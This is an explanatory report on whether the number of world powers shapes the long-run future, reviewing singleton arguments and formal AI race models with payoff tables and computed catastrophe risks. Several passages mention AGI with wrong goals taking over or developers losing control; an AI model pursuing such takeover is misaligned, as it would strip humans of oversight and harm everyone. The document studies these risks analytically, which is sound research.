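# Does the number of powers decide the long-run future? The arguments and the evidence

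## The claim that the number of powers decides the future

Polarity is the number of independent powers at the top level of a world order. A power is an agent or organized group, human or artificial, that no higher authority can compel. China and the United States are powers, but a company that a government can compel is not, however rich it gets. A multipolar world, like today's, has two or more powers, none of which can control the others.

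Some writers on the far future think it depends heavily on whether the world continues to have several powers or ends up with one. They argue that several powers would each have to keep up with the rest, so they would race to build dangerous technology and skimp on safety. In the very long run, their populations would grow until their members lived at bare subsistence, and they would spend the resources of space on outcompeting each other. A single power would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could stop to think and choose a future on its merits. In its strong form, the claim is that nothing else about the long-run future matters as much as whether there ends up being one power or more than one.

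International-relations scholars sometimes call a world with one superpower "unipolar". This is a weaker condition than having only one power, because a superpower can outspend everybody and still be unable to compel a rival that has nuclear weapons.

### What counts as a single power

The usual term for a one-power world is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were close enough to interfere.

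The agency could, for example, be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency. He would also count a world under a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough agents follow such a code and can check on each other, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. A singleton doesn't have to be uniform or heavy-handed, and it might contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

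What these arrangements share, for Bostrom, is the ability to solve global coordination problems. He names four that a world with many independent agencies at the top might never solve:

- **Arms races.** Future weapons could cause enormous destruction or even extinction, and a race is expensive even when no war follows.
- **A race to colonize space.** Bostrom relies here on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which colonists burn up the cosmic commons (the unclaimed matter and energy of space, open to whoever arrives first) unless a singleton stops them.
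- **Extreme inequality.** One state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of the world's resources.
- **Harmful evolutionary pathways.** Competition may favor traits that nobody values. A singleton could change which traits pay off.

Extreme inequality is an odd item on this list because, as Bostrom acknowledges, whoever wins the technological lead might well become a singleton. The harm would then come from how the world got to one power, not from having several at the end. He answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the gains more equally. That is plausible, but it concerns when a singleton forms and on whose terms.

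The concept's breadth is also a problem. If anything that solves global coordination problems counts as a singleton, then "only a singleton can solve them" is true by definition, and it gives no reason to prefer a world government to a good set of treaties. The claim only has content if we can count powers without first looking at how well they get along. Asking who can compel whom is mostly enough to do this. States under a treaty they can leave at will are still several powers, while states under a code whose enforcement none of them can resist amount to one. This test treats converged values differently than Bostrom does. Cultures that want the same things but cannot compel one another count as several powers, kept from conflict by their shared values.

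Some cases will remain borderline. Guive Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789), and a worldwide confederation of that kind would be just as hard to classify.

### A coordination problem in numbers

In a coordination problem, each party's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

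Two powers, A and B, now take the place of the prisoners. Each can hold back from a risky weapons program or race ahead with it. The numbers are invented and show the value of each outcome to each power, where higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, who faces the same payoffs. Both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

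Both powers racing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither power gains by changing only its own choice. A power that stopped racing by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either power could go from 3 to 4 by breaking it. Neither power has to be malicious or stupid for both to race, and explaining the table to them does not prevent it.

A simple version of the case for a singleton adds an authority above both sides that can fine a racer 2 points. Racing against a restrained rival then yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is worse than the 3 from holding back. Racing against another racer yields 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from holding back. Any fine above 1 point makes holding back the better choice whatever the other side does.

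But the result depends on the payoffs as much as on the number of players. If the authority is removed again and racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a rushed weapon also endangers its owner, A now prefers to hold back when B holds back (3 against 2). A still prefers to race when B races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria, and which one the powers end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. The outcomes can differ even though both versions of the game have two powers. Much of the dispute over polarity is about which version more closely resembles the world.

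### From several powers to a future nobody chose

The general argument applies this small game to the whole world over a very long time. It starts from what international-relations scholars call anarchy. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) describes anarchy as the lack of a higher authority to make and enforce laws among great powers, which leaves force as each one's last resort. He put the world's military spending at $2 trillion a year and counted it among the costs of anarchy.

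Next, a practice emerges that brings more wealth, more weapons or more people but sacrifices something people care about. Powers that adopt it gain on powers that do not. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Dafoe explained that pressure from the group with the advantage eventually reaches all the others, which either adopt the practice or lose their resources to the fitter group. This is competitive pressure, the loss that a party suffers if it declines to do what its rivals do. The practice spreads in either case, by imitation or by replacement, so a power that holds out loses resources without stopping the practice. Over enough rounds, the world ends up wherever the advantageous practices lead.

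Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which rivalry pushes the world onto a course that hardly anybody would have chosen. His main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. On this reading, which Assadi calls plausible but not proven, nearly all of humanity came to live in a way that most people would probably have rejected if given the choice.

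He defines an evolutionary future fairly narrowly. Competition set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, does not make a future evolutionary. Neither does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied, since the parties chose it. He also sets aside extinction, even when a failure to cooperate causes it.

Such a future could come about in two ways. If technology eventually stops advancing, one set of advantageous practices might stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the actors want, so that a later chance to stop and choose would come too late, because competition would already have shaped their preferences. Assadi's example is digital minds that copy and modify themselves to work better and gradually lose whatever does not help them compete. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they lose consciousness.

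An evolutionary future is not bad by definition. The separate term for a bad outcome is value erosion. Dafoe (2020) reached this idea in *AI Governance*, an earlier essay with the same main title as his chapter, by generalizing from safety. In a high-stakes race, developers of a technology cut corners on safety because it slows them down. The same logic should hold for anything else of value that trades off against competitive performance, and his possible present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In the long run, he argues, competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. Assadi takes value erosion to mean that competitive pressure permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. He finds it plausible that an evolutionary future would do this, because fitness and goodness are different properties and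 nobody has shown that they go together perfectly. He leaves open how bad such a future would be.

One objection is that life has got better despite centuries of competition. Dafoe replies that after the industrial revolution national power came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens, so decent policies happened to be competitive too. Machines that replace human labor could end that. Assadi notes that countries today keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects that they can do this only temporarily, while people live far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for selection to weed out the institutions that are inefficient at any given level of technology. Growth must stop eventually if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, and technological change may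 stop too.

This reply may well be right, but it implies that having several powers is not enough to produce the bad result, because wealth and the pace of change could hold off competitive pressure for centuries. The bad result also requires a trade-off between what people value and what helps a power win, rivals who can seize what a restrained power holds, and the lack of a binding agreement among the powers.

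### Three strengths of the claim

"The number of powers decides the future" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for the weakest claim as if it supported the strongest.

The mildest version of the claim is that polarity matters, meaning that, other things equal, going from several powers to one would change how good the future is likely to be. This is hard to deny. Even people who dread a world government accept it, because they expect the change to make the future worse.

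A much more demanding claim is that polarity matters more than any other variable. Defending it requires comparing polarity with its rivals. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) argues that people can influence the long-term future through the way values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. The paper argues against a different thesis of Bostrom's, that reducing existential risk should come before everything else, but the factors it lists are also rivals to polarity. A companion piece, *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026), adds that where defense dominates, the value of the future can vary continuously with how different value systems divide up the resources of space. Two worlds with the same number of powers could then differ enormously in value. The number of powers also doesn't distinguish a world split evenly between two powers from one split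 ninety-nine to one.

Timing also complicates the comparison. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. If he is right, the final number of powers is probably one whatever anyone does, and the interesting differences are in what kind of singleton forms and how competition affects everyone's values before then. Assadi points out that the reverse is also possible, since a world government might last a million years and then break up with almost all of the future still to come.

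The strongest claim is that the number of powers, or polarity, alone determines whether the future goes well. It implies that several powers guarantee a bad future and that a single power guarantees a good one. Dafoe comes closest to the first part when he suggests that the early campaigners for international control of nuclear weapons may have been right about the strategic logic, which was that human flourishing cannot coexist forever with ever more powerful technology and great-power competition. Assadi stops short of it because he thinks that strong agreements among powers or a strong advantage for defenders might also prevent a bad future. Almost all of the literature rejects the second part. Bostrom himself writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one would bring down a whole civilization. The strongest claim therefore fails, because it needs both parts to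 be true, and the remaining dispute is over whether polarity matters more than any other factor.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

Formal models are the best tool for isolating the effect of the number of powers, because a modeler can change that number and hold everything else fixed. They can also show which assumption a result depends on, as the change from 4 to 2 did above. They cannot show that real powers face the payoffs in the model. A payoff table also can't settle whether a single power would choose well, so that question needs philosophical argument. In experiments, real people play small versions of these games in groups of different sizes, but the stakes are modest and the players can walk away afterwards.

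History has the right stakes and actors, but it offers no world under a single power for comparison, since, as Assadi notes, no state has ever ruled the whole world. Historians can compare unified regions with divided ones, but even unified empires had neighbors. The recent conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct test of whether rivals in a dangerous race give up safety to keep pace. However, it covers a short period and only a few actors, and nobody can rerun it with a single developer.

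## Race models in which more competitors mean less safety

Many models of competing powers start from the arms-race argument, which has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. Each side arms because the other does, but if both double their arsenals, neither gains an advantage and both are poorer, even if the race never leads to war.

The statistical evidence on whether arms races also cause wars is mixed, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Early studies by Richardson and Wallace found that rapid arming and the outbreak of war tend to go together. Horn later found that short bursts of arming do not raise the risk of war. Sample found that most arms races come with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear buildups and races between bitter rivals do not.

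A race to develop a new technology adds another danger, because the development itself can go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which came from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory. A state can reduce this danger by working more slowly or spending more on safety, but a less careful rival may then finish first.

Most recent models are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the arms-race argument to AGI. Building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so whoever is willing to ignore safety may build it first. Officials might then accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology because falling behind a rival seems worse.

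People who want to race use the same argument. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the pro-racing view as the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects the table, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. But it accepts, as racers do, that speed reduces safety somewhat. Showing what happens when a third or a fifth competitor joins requires a model in which the number of competitors can vary, which a two-player table doesn't allow.

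### A race with any number of teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this kind, and several later models respond to it. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
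- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

Enmity, e, measures how bad a team finds a rival's success compared with a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 point to a team's score, which is a lot when µ is 1 and much less when µ is 4.

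Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Every team then chooses the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

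The team gains because its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth es. The total gain is ε × es/µ.

The loss comes from the races the team would have won anyway, a fraction 1/n of the total. In those races it now runs an extra risk ε of causing a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

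s = µ/(en)

whenever µ is below en. If µ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or 1 − µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

The derivation also shows why the number of teams matters. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, ε/µ, however many teams there are. But a team in a crowded race will probably lose, and only the winner's precautions affect safety, so each team has less reason to take them.

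The number of teams and their enmity enter this formula only as the product en. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1, so halving enmity reduces risk as much as halving the number of teams. If enmity is zero, even a hundred teams would all choose complete safety. This counts against the view that polarity matters more than anything else, because in this model how much the rivals dislike each other's success matters just as much.

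The step from one team to two differs from later steps, though, because the formula applies only when there are rivals. A lone team gains nothing by lowering its safety, so it chooses s = 1 and the risk is zero. With e = 1 and µ = 1, adding a second team raises the risk by 50 percentage points, and adding three more raises it by another 30. To that extent, the model supports distinguishing one power from several. But this result depends partly on the assumption that any team can be completely safe if it accepts the trade-offs. A real single power could misjudge the danger and cause a disaster even without rivals.

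### What the teams know about each other

The effect of extra teams can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. In equilibrium, weaker teams take more risk. A team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1) if x is below en − e + 1, and complete safety if x is above it.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the level of safety depends on the gap Δ between the top two. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must accept a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up gets about s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The leader therefore takes more risk when the gap is smaller.

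With enmity at 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 55.6% | 72.2% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

Five teams are riskier than two in most of the table. If nobody's capability is known and µ is 4, the risk is zero for both. Five teams are safer than two only when teams know just their own capability and µ is 4. In that case, a team takes no risk if its capability is above a cutoff, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. A disaster is possible only if the winner is below the cutoff, which means every team is below it. This happens 14% of the time with two teams and 24% of the time with five. But the best of five weak teams is usually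 close to the cutoff, so it takes an average risk of one in six, compared with one in three for the better of two, and the overall risk is slightly lower with five.

As µ grows, it becomes very unlikely that all five teams are weak, and having more teams reduces the risk by a larger factor. At µ = 8, the risk is 1.2% with two teams and 0.12% with five. The two curves cross near µ = 3.8, where the risk is about 5%. At this level of enmity, going from two teams to five makes the race safer only if the risk is already below about 5%, and otherwise makes it more dangerous.

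When every team's capability is public, adding teams always raises the risk, because the top two tend to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so at µ = 4 it falls from 1.33 with two teams to 0.67 with five.

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest, in all their cases, when teams have no information. At high enmity, public information is usually more dangerous than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace part of this to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their model, the odds of winning depend on the size of the lead and on a number m, which they call decisiveness. In a two-state race, a state that leads by 0.1 points wins about 52% of the time if m = 1 and over 99% of the time if m = 50. As m grows without limit, their basic model becomes a two-team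 version of Armstrong's.

They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then improves a state's odds of winning by more. They also find that when capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, unless the race is highly decisive.

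This has some bearing on polarity even though the number of states is fixed at two, because a two-power world is safe or dangerous depending on how much a small lead is worth. If neither state knows its own capability, both choose complete safety when decisiveness is low enough, but the same two states can be reckless when it is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that if the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, each state relies on the other to be careful and the overall risk goes up.

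### Racing at an expected loss

A firm may also join a race that it expects to be bad for everyone, including the winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

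They also identify a critical market size above which firms can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, yet still race. In an account of the work published by the policy school where she teaches (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

An invented example shows how joining a race can be rational even when it makes catastrophe more likely. Three firms are already racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Every firm, racing or not, loses 20 points in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 10 if there is none. A fourth firm that stays out expects 0.4 × (−20) = −8. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 42%, so it expects 0.42 × (−20) + 0.58 × 0.25 × 10 = −6.95. Joining is the better choice, even though a firm certain to win would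 still expect 0.42 × (−20) + 0.58 × 10 = −2.6.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer in this model. It also makes the outcome more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical market size, but can make it safer when there are fewer firms, because developers can put more into safety as well as capability. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

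Competitors' approach to safety matters here too, as well as their number. According to UChicago Harris, the model allows for a government project that puts safety first. Although this would add a competitor, it could lower the risk by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly could have a similar effect on its rivals.

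These firms are not powers, and most of these policies need a government to carry them out. Rival states could face the same trade-off between speed and safety, but nobody would be able to limit their number or ration their resources.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes more starkly that, with two players, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice between deploying AGI first and waiting. The paper uses real options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as an option that its owner can exercise now or later. A large possible loss is normally a reason to wait. In Tan's game, however, the first player to deploy AGI takes almost everything, and a failed deployment ruins both players. The loss from ruin, D, therefore appears in the payoffs from both going first and waiting, and cancels out when a player compares them.

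Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows as D, the severity of the catastrophe, rises, because a worse catastrophe lowers the value of deployment but does not lead any player to wait. For the same reason, he expects that smaller disasters during the race would not stop it.

The cancellation requires the chance of ruin to be the same whether a player deploys or waits. In the invented example, the fourth firm raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, so a large enough loss would deter it from joining. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 20, the firm's expected payoff would be −40 if it stayed out and −40.55 if it joined. Tan's result fits a player who is convinced that the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously, but not a player whose own restraint would make everyone safer.

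Tan also discusses a two-player game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) with a more hopeful result. If a disaster would hurt a player more than being first would help, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, much as it did in the earlier payoff table when the reward for racing alone fell from 4 to 2. Tan replies that the players in that game choose before the race begins, while his are already racing. So the disagreement is partly about which situation the real competitors are in.

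He offers two ways to close the suicide region without removing a player. The first would make a player who caused ruin liable for a penalty equal to the cost to both players, 2D. The second is an agreement to share the prize, which makes coming second less bad. Among powers, no higher authority can collect the penalty. Sharing the prize needs only an agreement that the powers would keep, so it is more relevant to a world that stays multipolar.

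### When two rivals are the worst case

In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), extra competitors have nearly the opposite effect. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A lone developer would choose a safer level than competitors do. Among competitors, the most reckless outcome occurs with two, and adding more makes the best available equilibrium safer, or at least no worse.

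In one of his examples, each player values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. In the best equilibrium, the risk of catastrophe is about 7% with two players and just under 5% with five. There is also always a bad equilibrium, in which everybody is as reckless as possible. This is the only equilibrium if being slightly stronger nearly guarantees victory.

Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because recklessness harms the players differently in the two models. In the older model, a team's lack of precautions matters only if it wins, so each of five teams discounts the danger by four-fifths. In Polborn's model, a player who loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk whether or not it wins. Its own loss from a catastrophe is as large with five players as with two, but the benefit is smaller because a small increase in strength is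 less likely to beat four rivals than one. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model in which more firms make the race riskier. His two models make the same assumptions about rationality and reach opposite results because they differ in how recklessness benefits and harms the players.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes it possible to compare the number of labs with the size of the reward for speed. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before dangerous systems arrive. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough, and Gan derives the minimum reduction:

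N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. κ is how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that binds all labs, the minimum is r. It is also r for a single lab, since there is no contest when N = 1.

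| Set-up | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In these results, labs race harder when there are more of them. But removing one of three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three and removing the reward for speed lowers it by 63. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities. No lab can get ahead, and each is fully exposed to the danger its research adds to, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule even though there are just as many of them.

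These numbers are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three racing labs behave as that scenario requires. The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the steps. If each lab first counts all of the danger from its own research while the contest continues, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. The contest then accounts for 39% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% when the contest is removed first.

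The effect of adding labs also depends on how the model assigns danger to them. Gan's main version divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so adding a lab changes incentives but does not directly add danger. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

### The assumptions that do the work

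The most influential assumption is that one winner takes most of the gains. In Gan's model, making the contest half as sensitive to speed reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one of the three labs would bring. Whether real races have this form is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that enthusiasts may overestimate the benefits of winning. If losers could keep their independence and catch up later, a race between several powers would be much less like the dangerous cases in these models.

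Most of the models also let each competitor choose only once. Armstrong and his co-authors describe a ratchet in which teams keep lowering their safety a little in response to one another, but they calculate only the end point. No team can watch a rival, slow down when the rival does, and speed up again if it cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change their speed at any date, and finds some equilibria in which they pause and others in which they race constantly. Modeling a single choice is reasonable for a final decision to deploy something irreversible, but a poor approximation of years of development that others can observe.

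Every model here assumes that safety slows a team down, either by subtracting from its score or by using resources that could have gone to capability. This is plausible for testing and delay, but less obvious for work that makes a technology both safer and more useful. Even where safety takes few resources, competition can cancel part of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

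Finally, the basic models treat the rivals as alike. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity and the same distribution of capability. Differences between real rivals can matter more than how many there are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a leader and a laggard. It finds that a laggard with little capability, or with only moderate hostility toward the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

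In Polborn's model, the player who values victory most determines how reckless everyone is. His example has two players and a risk of about 7%. If one of them valued winning at half the loss from a catastrophe instead of a tenth, the risk would rise to 23%, even with no additional players and the other player as cautious as before.

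## Race models in which rivals watch each other and can stop

If rivals can watch and respond to each other, a power that stops racing can hope that the others will notice and stop too. One-shot models leave this out, so dangers that seem to come from the number of rivals in those models may come from what the rivals can see and expect of each other.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Two powers in a prisoner's dilemma will break a pause unless something changes their payoffs, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. The earlier payoff table became an assurance game when the value of racing alone fell from 4 to 2. Neither side then wants to break a pause that it expects the other to keep, so they can start one if each is confident enough that the other will stop too.

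*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The paper first lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a takeover by AGI with the wrong goals, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by a state that fears losing. Learning to build AGI that does what its developers intend would remove only the first of these dangers.

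That change lowers the payoff from racing, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a state still does better by racing whether its rival races (1 rather than 0) or not (4 rather than 3). It becomes an assurance game only if racing alone is worth less than 3. Two of their other arguments suggest that it might be. One is that most of the dangers would remain after a victory. The other is that the winner might not get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. This might require AI fifteen levels of capability ahead of the rival's, say, rather than one. A state that fell behind could also steal the leader's AI model or sabotage its data centers.

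These are good reasons to think that 4 is too high, but they don't establish that the true value is below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but they argue that nobody can be certain of this and that each side's actions affect the other's. A table in which both sides choose at the same time cannot represent that effect.

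### Where two watchful firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which each of two firms can respond when the other stops. Two AI executives had said they would favor a pause if everyone else paused, and the economists wanted to know why such a pause is hard to arrange.

In the model, both firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the technology also creates a disaster hazard, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that ends everyone's gains. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Using the technology creates no hazard, so the firms can keep earning profits safely once both have stopped.

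Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case in which each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They find a limit on how far the technology can go by imagining a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. This firm overestimates the gain from continuing, because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that in fact keeps pace. Eventually the hazard outweighs even this exaggerated gain, and no equilibrium takes the technology past that point. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and now really does face a rival that has stopped, so it prefers to stop too. Each firm can foresee this, so it knows that it can end the race by stopping.

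There is also a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times below it.

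One example is a contest for shares of a prize. A firm's share is proportional to e^(kx), where x is the level of its technology and k measures how strongly shares respond to a lead. When a firm with share s advances, its share grows at the proportional rate k(1 − s). Two tied firms each have half the prize, so for each of them this rate is k/2. If the prize doesn't grow and the hazard is constant, both firms stop immediately whenever the hazard is at least k/2.

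Fudenberg and Koh remark that the argument for the upper limit extends to more than two firms, but they do not calculate the limit for this contest. The following calculation is this report's extension of their example. Each of n tied firms has a share of 1/n, so it gains k(1 − 1/n) by pushing on.

| Number of tied firms | Gain from pushing on | Does a hazard of 0.6k guarantee that all stop at once? |
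|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5k | Yes |
| 3 | 0.67k | No |
| 5 | 0.8k | No |

A firm with a fifth of the prize has more left to win than a firm with half of it, so it takes a greater hazard to stop five firms than two. Even without the guarantee, five firms may eventually stop racing. If four stopped, the fifth would continue only until it held 40% of the prize, when its gain would have fallen to 0.6k.

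### When news travels slowly

When a firm stops, its rival may not find out right away. Until it does, the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses profits to it and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium because the hazard never falls and the race never ends. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so a long delay makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

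When each firm detects the other's actions quickly enough, both stop in every equilibrium. But each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may continue for a while past the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot approaches zero as the detection delay does.

Their numerical example suggests that monitoring has to be very poor to cause an endless race by itself. If one unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. The firms discount the future at 10% a year, and the hazard is 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster in any year of racing. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 15 years. With a delay that long, the news has only about a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster. Even this small chance of a response nearly justifies stopping,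 because stopping is worth so much in this example.

### When a firm doubts its rival

Doubts about the rival's character can do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is rational with some probability and otherwise never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of two years, and the other values as before, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens in equilibrium |
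|---|---|
| Below 9% | No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or no firm may ever stop |
| Above 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, and an endless race between them becomes less likely as trust rises |

If a firm stops when trust is low, its rival will probably carry on, and the firm will have given up profits without escaping the danger. Two rational firms therefore both race. When trust is moderate, stopping together on a known date works, but neither firm is willing to stop first. When trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile. For example, if each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

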